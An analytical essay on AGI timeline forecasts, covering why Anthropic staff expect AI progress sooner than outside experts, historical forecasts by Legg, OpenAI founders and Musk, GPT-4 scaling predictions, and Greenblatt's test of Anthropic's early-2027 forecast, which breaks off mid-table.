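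The date of 2050 is earlier than the experts' full view implies, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. An expert with these numbers gives AGI a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance by 2050 and a 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% chance by 2065, with the probability reaching 50% at around 2057. Amodei, by contrast, gave about even odds that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had already found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings.

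But the institute and Anthropic asked about different things. A system that is brilliant at biology and poor at everything else could make a Nobel-level discovery, while a single occupation that AI couldn't master would delay AGI as the institute defines it. The same person could therefore expect the discovery by 2030 and AGI in 2050 without contradiction. The institute also asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, which may be years after AGI arrives. Questions of this kind are easy to misread. The institute had to revise its first report on the panel after readers found that it had misinterpreted one, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

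Company staff and outside experts probably do disagree, given how far apart Amodei and the panel are, but no one can say by how many years until both groups answer the same question.

### What staff see

Anthropic favors the explanation that its staff have more experience with AI. The company's economists found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong among staff and the public. They concluded that the two groups seem to differ in their experience of what AI can do, not in their theories of the labor market. A companion piece listed on Anthropic's *Economics* page is titled *Working at the frontier shapes expectations for the future*.

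Staff at AI companies experience AI differently from most outsiders. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. As staff adopted new AI tools, they wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Most outsiders find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

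Staff may also know about models that the company hasn't released. Anthropic has said that its research institute has "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". If this knowledge were the main reason for the gap, staff would probably have rated present-day AI much more highly than the public did, but they didn't.

A more plausible version of the argument is that staff can better judge how fast AI is progressing. Two people can agree on what AI can do now and disagree about how fast it is improving, and the one who has watched it for longer has the better estimate. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) covered an outside group's estimate, published in November, that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Employees would have noticed much of that change as it happened.

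Peter McCrory, one of the survey's economists, put Anthropic about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI, according to DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026). That head start could easily lead staff to forecast dates a year or two earlier than outsiders do, but it would not by itself move a forecast from 2050 to 2030. For that, staff would have to learn something in those eighteen months that changes their view of the next twenty years, such as evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

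Private information also stays private only briefly, because anyone can test a model once a company releases it. If the gap came mainly from early access, outsiders should keep moving to the position that staff held some months before, and they have moved a little. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters to rate, on a ten-point scale, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Surveying the same people matters because a group's average can change simply when different people join it, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out.

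Public expectations moved in the same direction, though over weeks and in a new sample. When Morning Consult repeated Anthropic's questions in September, the share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. Warnings from people inside Anthropic had been in the news that month, so some respondents may have been repeating what insiders said. If so, their agreement adds little evidence that insiders are right.

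### Who joins and who leaves

A company can end up with unusually early forecasts because of who joins it, without changing anyone's mind. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes this argument. People's forecasts for human-level AI depend partly on what they know about the field and partly on other things, such as general optimism or their reading of the history of technology. Optimists are more likely to go into AI research, and the most optimistic are more likely to work on AGI, so their forecast dates will be earlier than those of randomly chosen people who had learned just as much about AI.

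AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, analyzed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of published predictions. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median for other AI researchers. People outside AI generally gave even later dates. Selection would produce this pattern, but AI Impacts acknowledges that better knowledge could too.

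To estimate how large the selection bias might be, AI Impacts reasoned that wishful thinking and the planning fallacy would also make researchers' dates too early, while few biases would make them too late. Selection can therefore explain at most the whole gap between the groups, which was about twenty years between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several decades more between AI researchers and people outside the field. These upper limits are uncertain because the collection's statements from 2000 onwards included only 13 by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers. AI Impacts still concluded that published predictions were probably too early by "roughly decades", although its reasoning supports only an upper limit on the bias, not an estimate of its size.

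A simple example shows how selection alone could move a group's average by twenty years. Suppose people's expected years for AGI follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 2060 and a standard deviation of 25 years, so that about two-thirds of people give a year between 2035 and 2085. Everyone whose year is earlier than 2060 joins an AI company, and everyone else works elsewhere. The average of the lower half of a normal distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations below the overall average:

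2060 − 0.8 × 25 = 2040

The average forecast inside the companies is 2040, though nobody reasoned badly or changed their mind. Forecasts inside also vary less, with a standard deviation of about 15 years instead of 25. Employees would find that most of their colleagues agree with them, and might take this as a sign that they are right.

The skew would arise even if people differed only in the evidence they had seen, not in temperament, and all weighed that evidence correctly. Those whose evidence pointed to a later date for AGI would still have gone to work elsewhere, so the companies' forecasts would leave that evidence out.

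The example exaggerates. Companies hire some doubters, and plenty of believers never apply. A bell curve this wide also puts about 9% of people's dates before 2026, which makes little sense for a forecast made now. In the example, selection also moves the outsiders' average to 2080, as far from 2060 as the insiders' average. But AI companies employ few people compared with the rest of the world, so the real effect on outsiders should be small. If only the 5% with the earliest dates had joined, the average among everyone else would have moved by less than three years.

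Anthropic's early history fits this explanation well. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good. Its members came to regard AI as one of the most neglected risks. Before Anthropic offered them a job, people in these circles had usually decided that AI would become very powerful.

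Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who published an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe in 2021, is a well-documented case of someone whose views on AI were formed before he worked at an AI company. In 2019 he joined the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on a team whose hypotheses he later summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he announced that he would start at Anthropic that November.

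Ivan Vendrov took a similar route. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls choosing in 2022 between an offer from Anthropic and a contract with OpenAI's governance team. After lunch at Anthropic's office, he discussed with a co-founder how to make AI go well, and argued that the government would act far too late. He was writing from memory about a junior job, and two people are a small sample, but both were working on the consequences of powerful AI, or about to start, before Anthropic could influence them.

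The idea that doubters leave has less support. The departures that make the news are mostly by believers. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 over safety, and in November spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on AI that autonomously builds more powerful AI. Few people would give up a job over that danger if they thought it was fifty years away. Resignations like Coxon's should, if anything, make the average forecast inside the company slightly later. Employees who lose interest in AGI may also leave, but reporters have little reason to write about them.

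Hiring should also have selected less for belief in near-term AGI as Anthropic grew. A company of a few dozen people can recruit almost entirely from those who share its outlook, but one with more than 5,000 employees also needs lawyers, accountants and salespeople. Yet the poll, which covered every department, found that 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Either the newer employees already held this view when they joined, or many of them adopted it afterward.

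### Money, status and the chief executive's talks

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Anthropic asks job candidates a blunt question about money because Amodei is concerned that people are joining for the wrong reasons. A recruiter had earlier asked Vendrov whether he wanted to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the co-founders had. The sums involved have since grown. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026, though its value later fell closer to $1 trillion.

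Money can make beliefs about near-term AGI harder to give up, though it can't have created the beliefs of people who held them before there were any shares. It can also strengthen selection. For example, a job offer might include shares that will be worth $3 million if AGI arrives within five years and $300,000 if it doesn't. The shares are worth $1.92 million on average to an applicant who gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by then, but $570,000 to one who gives it 10%. The first applicant therefore has a stronger financial reason to accept, even if both care only about money and report their forecasts honestly.

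The survey gives limited support to the idea that staff were exaggerating to raise the value of their shares. Employees had no obvious reason to give an early date in an internal poll. According to DoNews, staff also expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, compared with 8% among the public, and a forecast of mass unemployment seems unlikely to help promote the company. The company published the results about five weeks before its shares began trading, which could have affected what it chose to publish, but staff had already answered in August.

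Status may influence everyday opinions more than money does. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's account of how Amodei leads Anthropic through essays, long Slack memos and twice-monthly all-staff talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". The Post credited these with establishing "a constellation of beliefs". Like the directive leaders in Leana's layoff experiment, Amodei has made his views known early, and he often repeats his dates for powerful AI. A new employee who hears them every two weeks from someone whose earlier bets have made colleagues rich has social as well as intellectual reasons to agree.

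Selection best explains the views of Anthropic's first employees, since many of them came from groups that already expected powerful AI. Daily work with AI and the views of colleagues probably matter more for the thousands who joined later, but the survey can't separate these two influences. The evidence that money changes what people sincerely believe is weak, mostly because nobody has compared the forecasts of employees who hold many shares with those of employees who hold few.

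### How much weight insiders deserve

Recent forecasting errors by outsiders are a good reason to listen to insiders. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best model at the time could manage tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could manage tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four-fifths of the progress the experts expected in eight months had happened in under three weeks. Anthropic's staff had presumably known about Mythos for some time. If outsiders often have to revise their forecasts toward those of insiders, they should make part of that adjustment in advance.

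But the Mythos result shows only that the panel underestimated the speed of progress. Nobody published a forecast by Anthropic's staff on the same question, and the staff might have overestimated the speed by as much.

A long-range forecast also requires more than expertise about AI models. Someone who knows how good next year's model will be doesn't necessarily know how quickly hospitals will use it or what will happen to unemployment. Google's employees knew their own projects better than anyone else and were still too optimistic about when those projects would finish.

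Anthropic wrote in its statement of core views on AI safety that almost everyone who had thought their own work might be among the biggest developments in history had been wrong, "often laughably so". It still considered rapid progress likely enough to prepare for, which is a more modest claim than saying it would happen.

The superforecasters are a useful comparison because they have a record of accuracy and, for the most part, no job in AI that could bias them. Their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts', so skeptics of AI companies' dates can't argue that neutral people always expect slower progress. But it was still about two decades later than the dates given by people like Amodei. Readers might reasonably give insiders' forecasts most of the weight on what models will do in the next few months, and much less on the state of the economy in 2030.

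### What would separate the explanations

The most useful data would be forecasts that people made before an AI company hired them. If new employees already gave early dates for AGI when they applied, selection would explain the gap. If their dates became earlier only after they started work, the cause would have to be experience, colleagues or incentives. Carlsmith's published estimates provide such a record for one person. OpenAI's early staff votes on AGI dates record a group's views at particular moments, but not what the voters believed before joining.

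Candidates who turned down an offer would make a good comparison group because the same recruiters chose them, but they never worked at the company. If their forecasts later diverged from those of people who accepted, the job would be the likely reason, especially if both groups had initially predicted similar dates for AGI.

A company could test the effect of information by recording forecasts just before and after it gives a team access to an unreleased model. If access matters, that team's predicted dates should move first, and those of other departments and outsiders should follow when the model comes out. If social pressure matters, signed and anonymous answers should differ. Researchers could test the effect of money by comparing colleagues who do similar work but hold different amounts of stock, then asking them again after they sell or leave.

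An independent group, rather than recruiters, should collect applicants' AGI forecasts and keep them sealed until the hiring decision is made. Otherwise, applicants who know what Anthropic believes will be tempted to give the date they think it wants.

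## Early forecasts at DeepMind and OpenAI

When Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, he had been forecasting AGI for roughly the same date since 1999. His forecast therefore can't have originated from his job at the company or his stake in it, which is rare for an insider. OpenAI's founders, by contrast, made most of their early forecasts while running the organization, often in emails to its main funder.

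### Legg's date of 2028

In a December 2009 blog post, *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, Legg wrote that he expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028 and was 90% confident that it would come between 2018 and 2036. On December 31, 2011, he wrote that he was leaving the forecast unchanged, as "a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025", provided nothing like a nuclear war got in the way.

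A log-normal distribution rises steeply and falls off slowly, so its mode (the most likely year) comes before its median (the year by which the chance reaches 50%), and its median comes before its mean. Legg's median was therefore about 2027. He did not say what would count as success. In a 2011 interview he called "human level" a "rather vague term", because a machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others.

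In that interview he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, again assuming no war or disaster. The log-normal curve he restated the same year had a similar central date but left less than a 1% chance of a wait beyond 2050, compared with 10% in the interview.

Legg has repeated the date ever since. In 2023 he told Patel that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 (Losey, 2023, *Shane Legg’s Vision*). In December 2025 he gave the same odds for "minimal AGI", an AI agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expected full AGI, which could also do exceptional things such as develop new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

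Keeping the same odds as the date approaches makes the forecast bolder. If we spread Legg's 2011 probabilities evenly between 2018 and 2028, each year gets 4 percentage points. By the end of 2025, the period to which he had given 38 points had passed without AGI, and only 12 of the remaining 62 points fell before the end of 2028. Someone who had learned nothing since 2011 except that AGI had not yet arrived would then have given it a 19% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Legg still said 50%, so he must have counted the progress of those years as strong evidence. That is reasonable, but the definition may also have kept his odds up, since minimal AGI could be easier to reach than what he had in mind in 2009.

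Two of his supporting predictions set dates that were too early. He expected computers capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second to be commonplace by 2020, but the first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard ranking did so in 2022. At the end of 2011, he also expected that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" that could learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and solve simple problems it had not seen before. The closest match was probably Gato, a DeepMind model that could chat, caption images and move a robot arm, but could not process sound. It appeared in 2022, more than two years after his predicted date.

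Legg's date was typical of people who worked on AGI. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* reports that, in a collection of published predictions, 54% of those by AGI researchers put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. Only 8% of the AGI researchers' predictions were for more than 75 years away, compared with 23% of the other researchers'. Many people have predicted AGI within a generation, and Legg's forecast is famous partly because its date, unlike some of theirs, has not yet passed.

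Under Legg's own log-normal curve, AGI had roughly an even chance of arriving by the end of 2026, so its absence so far counts only mildly against him. His co-founder Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has moved toward Legg's forecast date. *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Hassabis had shortened his forecast to 2028 or 2029. According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which may be a harder test than Legg's minimal AGI. The two men have worked together for sixteen years, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

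### Forecasts in OpenAI's emails

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in February 2018, and later sued it for abandoning its charitable mission. The lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. Several emails contain dated forecasts, and co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote most of these to Musk, then OpenAI's main donor.

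| Written | Forecast | Due | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2017 | OpenAI will "completely solve" adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool an AI | August 2017 | Still unsolved years later |
| July 2017 | Its bot will beat all humans at one-on-one Dota 2, a video game | August 2017 | It beat top professionals that month, but other players soon found ways to win |
| July 2017 | A physical robot hand will solve a Rubik's cube | September 2017 | October 2019, and in only a fifth of attempts at the hardest scrambles |
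| July 2017 | Robotics will be "completely solved" | July 2020 | Nowhere near |
| July 2017 | AI will prove a long-open theorem | July 2020 | About five years late |
| July 2017 | AIs will consistently win programming competitions | July 2020 | About five years late |
| July 2017 | There will be convincing chatbots, but none will pass the Turing test | July 2020 | Arguable; ChatGPT came in late 2022 |
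| January 2018 | OpenAI will solve safety, at least "in broad strokes" | January 2021 | No; in 2023 it set a new four-year deadline |

Some of these misses were large. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) placed GPT-4, then the company's best model, below the 5th percentile of contestants on Codeforces, a programming competition site. That was almost three years after AIs were supposed to be winning such contests.

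The clearest success was the Dota bot. Sutskever already had a measured result to base his forecast on, since the bot had beaten OpenAI's best test player. That player ranked in North America's top 30 and won about 30% of his games against the top one-on-one player. The robot hand had solved the cube only in simulation, and doing it with a physical hand took two years instead of two months. In December 2018 Altman still planned to show the hand solving a cube early the next year.

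Sutskever also forecast AGI itself. He saw good reason to believe that hardware for AI would become ten times faster every year for four or five years. In as little as four years, he wrote, a single overnight experiment would use enough computing to give "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", if researchers had the right algorithm. He expected them to find it within another two to four years. This implies that AGI would arrive in 2023 to 2025 at the earliest. He thought it could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware.

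The hardware forecast was far off. A tenfold increase every year for five years would be a factor of 100,000, but Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022 was about eight times as fast as its 2017 chip at comparable arithmetic. Companies made up some of the difference by buying far more chips. Sutskever was right that computing power would drive progress, but mostly wrong about the method. He and Brockman expected AGI to come from programs that learn by competing against each other, as the Dota bot did. The main advances came instead from models trained to predict text.

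The emails are a poor sample of what people at OpenAI believed, because lawyers and company spokespeople chose which ones to release in a dispute over money and control. The July 2017 email also included a request to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which gave Sutskever a reason to make success sound close. In February 2016, Musk wrote that solving "concepts" didn't sound very hard, and that DeepMind's chance of creating a true "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever replied more cautiously that several other problems stood in the way and that the field lacked key ideas.

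AI researchers outside the companies erred in the other direction. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace surveyed people who had published at two leading AI conferences, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In the 2022 survey, which had mostly new respondents, the date was 2059. Respondents also sometimes forecast future dates for things AI could already do. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to group previously unseen objects into classes in 2025, but Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compares their forecasts with events, judges that it could do so by 2021.

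Insiders' short-range forecasts seem to have improved since 2017. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. By contrast, the robot hand took more than ten times as long as Sutskever expected. But Todd graded mostly public claims about the whole field, while the forecasts in the 2017 emails were for results from particular projects, where the planning fallacy should be strongest.

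### OpenAI's staff votes

OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reported that their estimates differed widely and that half the lab thought AGI was likely within 15 years, or by about 2035. Staff mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond.

In 2020, half of OpenAI's staff did not expect AGI within 15 years. Its leaders had been bolder, at least with donors. In January 2018, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI "can really happen" within ten years. He was describing a fundraising pitch, and "can" is weaker than "will", but the gap between leaders and staff resembles the one between NASA's managers and engineers. The staff's median forecast was still about 25 years earlier than that of the researchers Grace surveyed.

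The wide spread of answers is evidence against groupthink about dates. If employees had felt strong pressure to agree with their leaders, or had talked themselves into a shared view, their answers should have been closer together. The answers varied even though some staff had reacted strongly to the lab's own results. In April 2018, Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, told him after speaking to Altman that the Dota bot's rapid improvement was making people at OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought.

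But people can disagree about when AGI will arrive and still share the unexamined assumption that it will, which a vote on the date does not test. A wide spread of answers also doesn't mean that each person was well calibrated. If one employee is certain of 2025 and another is certain of 2050, the answers look varied, yet both people are overconfident. Hao reported the results of only one vote. To test for polarization, we would need results from several years to see whether the spread narrowed as the company grew and its models improved.

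Too little time has passed to test the vote well. If we treat it as a group forecast of a 50% chance of AGI within 15 years, with the same chance in each year that AGI has not yet arrived, it implies about a 27% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, so the group should have expected that AGI would not have arrived yet.

### Musk's zero

On December 26, 2018, Musk emailed OpenAI's leaders to say that "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%". He wrote that raising several hundred million dollars would not be enough because OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". OpenAI (2024) published the email in March 2024, in response to his lawsuit.

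Musk's forecast was wrong. OpenAI was worth $852 billion by the time a jury sided with it in the suit in 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk could reply that his forecast made an exception for a change in resources, and OpenAI's resources did change. It created a for-profit company in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. But that was not billions a year, and OpenAI was a serious rival by 2020, when it released the language model GPT-3.

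Musk was more accurate about cost. In October 2020 Altman told him in a text message that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). But Musk wrongly thought that nobody would provide the money. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, quoted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he predicted that donors who saw a figure of $10 billion would "run to the hills". By OpenAI's account, Musk said in mid-January 2018 that a plan to sell digital tokens had solved the funding problem, but saw "certain failure" by the end of the month, so at least one of those judgements was much too confident.

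Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, made a similar error in the same week. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, Musk's car company, and saw no other way for OpenAI to reach Google's scale of funding within a decade. He put Google's value at $800 billion. Eight years later OpenAI was valued at more than that, although a valuation is not the same as steady income.

The difference between 0% and 1% hardly affects a Brier score. If the event happens, a forecast of 0% scores 1 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.98. The difference matters much more under the logarithmic score, where the penalty is −ln(*p*) and *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty for 1% is 4.6, and for 0% it is infinite. No evidence can change the mind of a person who truly gives something no chance, because updating on evidence multiplies their probability by some number, and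 zero times any number is zero.

Some outsiders were less sure that OpenAI would fail. Reid Hoffman and Khosla Ventures invested in its new company, although OpenAI advised them in the terms to think of the money as a donation. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. An investor who cared only about money and expected either the full return or nothing would therefore have needed to believe the chance of success was at least 1%.

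Musk may not have meant 0% as a forecast. He wanted OpenAI to become part of Tesla, and had told Zilis that OpenAI had little chance of being a serious force if he focused on AI at Tesla. He also overestimated rivals on purpose. In 2016 he wrote that this was far better than underestimating them, and in the December 2018 exchange he told Altman to "always overestimate competitors". The rule can be useful for planning, but anyone who follows it will give biased probabilities.

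Musk erred in the opposite direction on AGI itself. In 2020 he said AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In 2022 he said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, and in 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, marked the 2024 prediction as missed. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest. Legg has kept the same target year as it approached, while Musk's date has usually been a year or two away, or a few years at most. Musk's record also shows that believing in near-term AGI doesn't necessarily make someone hopeful about a particular AI company.

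### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI's most accurate early forecasts were about narrower questions. Training a large model is too expensive to repeat, so the company used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's performance before it was finished.

The first prediction concerned GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. It trained small models in the same way as GPT-4 and fitted their results to a curve:

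L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here *C* is the amount of computing used in training, and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of computing can remove. Because *b* is negative, each tenfold increase in computing shrinks the rest of the loss by the same proportion. If ten times the computing cuts the rest from 1 to 0.8, then 10,000 times the computing cuts it to 0.8⁴, or 0.41. The small models used as little as one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main training run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

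The second prediction was for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Success rates don't follow a simple curve, but OpenAI found that the average of their negative logarithms roughly does:

−average(log pass rate) = α × C⁻ᵏ

This helps explain why an ability can seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a model solves a typical problem 1% of the time, and each increase in computing power halves the negative logarithm of its success rate. The success rate rises to 10% after the first halving, 32% after the second and 56% after the third. The improvement is smooth, but a user might not notice it until the second or third halving.

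OpenAI recorded its predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, because small models solved them too rarely to measure, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions, based on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, were very accurate for one group and almost as accurate for four others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On another test, Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had tended to get worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did very well, so extending the earlier trend would have produced a badly wrong prediction.

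A later study suggests that OpenAI's coding forecast extrapolated over an unusually large range of compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less compute to predict the success rate of the one trained with the most. For the models and benchmark it tested, the forecasts were useful only when the smaller training runs used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. OpenAI had extrapolated over a factor of a thousand. It also chose which results to publish, so its successes don't show how often such forecasts work.

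Outsiders couldn't have made the same predictions, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, its training compute or the results of the small runs. Insiders also had little reason to exaggerate, since a bad estimate could have wasted an expensive training run. But they had no similar curve for predicting public demand, and ChatGPT's popularity surprised them.

These curves leave out several things needed to forecast a date for AGI. They show how well a model will perform with a given amount of computing, but not the year in which anyone will be able to afford it. They apply only if the training method stays the same, and researchers keep changing it. They also don't show what loss, or what score on short programming problems, a model would need to do most people's jobs. OpenAI could fit its curves to many small runs and learn within months whether the predictions were right, but nobody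 has a series of smaller AGIs from which to extrapolate.

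## Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic has forecast that what it calls "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examined the forecast in November 2025 in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* As far as he knows, Anthropic is the only AI company with an official date for AGI. The forecast is for the first half of 2027, so nobody can yet say whether it was right. But we can check how confidently Anthropic made it, and whether events in 2026 were what we would expect if powerful AI were about to arrive.

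### How the wording changed

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, and work alone for hours, days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer.

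Five months later, on March 6, Anthropic (2025) told the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a web post about the submission, Anthropic wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" and credited this view to Amodei's essay, although he had written nothing that strong.

Someone who gives powerful AI a 10% chance of emerging by early 2027 can honestly say that it "could emerge" by then, whereas "we expect" suggests a probability above 50%. The submission also contained a bolder sentence, "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029. Greenblatt took that to imply a probability of perhaps 80%, but this is consistent with a chance of only about 25% by early 2027.

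Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that something like the early-2027 forecast was still the company's view. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic except Clark and Amodei who expected powerful AI that soon, though he thought many employees expected it only somewhat later. OpenAI's founders had also made bolder forecasts than their staff, so a company's official date may be a poor guide to what most employees believe.

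In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated his 2024 definition of powerful AI in full. He wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further out. He saw "a decent chance" of it arriving within one to two years and a very strong chance of it arriving within the next few. He presented this as the same estimate he had given in the October 2024 essay, but repeating the interval 15 months later moved the end of the one-to-two-year window from October 2026 to January 2028.

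In 2026, Anthropic's leaders also seem to have put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 below 50%. Amodei gave even odds that it would arrive within one to three years, which implies less than 50% for the first year alone. In May, Clark told Axios there was at least a 60% chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. An AI that met Amodei's definition could presumably do this. If Clark had still given powerful AI a 50% chance by early 2027, a figure near 60% would have left only about 10 percentage points for the next year and a half.

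In the latest dated restatement, from June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, the steady improvement of models with more computing power, held for "only a year or two longer". That means mid-2027 to mid-2028. The date had moved later again, but "likely" is stronger than "could", even with a condition.

### Greenblatt's test

It is hard to check whether an AI is smarter than a Nobel winner, so Greenblatt asked what work such a system could take over. He concluded that powerful AI should be able to do all or nearly all AI research without human help, and advance the field at least as fast as people would. It should be able to do the same for the remote part of scientific research at almost any single company or laboratory in most fields. It should also be able to do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely,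 though there might not be enough chips for it to do them all at once.

Greenblatt would call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously could not do any of these things by the start of July 2027. He took "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year, and allowed two more to be charitable. AI research should be the easiest of the three to judge, because AI companies will try hard to automate their own work as soon as they can. A secret system would count, because Anthropic did not predict that anyone would release powerful AI by then. Greenblatt expected strong public evidence to appear soon after such a system existed.

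Greenblatt put the chance that the forecast would come true at 6%. Anthropic had given no number, so he assumed it meant about 50%. He thinks AI at least this capable will more likely than not arrive within ten years, and his 6% already includes some deference to Amodei and others who expect it very soon. The comparison is therefore between two degrees of belief in near-term AGI.

Greenblatt mainly argued that powerful AI by early 2027 would require progress far faster than the existing trend. METR's measurements implied that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 16 hours, and an 80% chance of completing tasks that take 3 hours. Greenblatt expected AI to do worse on ordinary engineering work inside an AI company than on METR's tasks, which are well defined and have checkable answers. Even if AI fully automated that engineering, powerful AI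 might still be one to four years away, because AI would also have to master other kinds of research and many rarely used skills.

Amodei's case rests partly on a feedback loop. AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, which helps the company build the next model sooner, and that model can then do more of the work. He thought AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation by itself. Greenblatt agreed that such a loop could bring powerful AI sooner, but thought it would have a large effect only at a higher level of AI ability. He estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%.

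He had more sympathy for the objection that the time-horizon trend was short and might be a poor guide. Eighteen months earlier, AI could barely do multi-step software engineering, and every benchmark anyone could name seemed likely to be beaten within a year or two. Partly because of this objection, he gave a 15% chance that by the end of 2026 AI would help AI companies as much as making all their engineers more than ten times as fast.

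### The path to March 2027

Greenblatt knew of only one prediction from Anthropic for the months before powerful AI was due, a forecast about computer code. So he worked out what would have to happen first for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027 without a sudden breakthrough. He started with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and shortened its timeline to about 60% of its original length.

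| Date | What AI would do inside the company |
| --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Make research engineers 1.3 times as fast |
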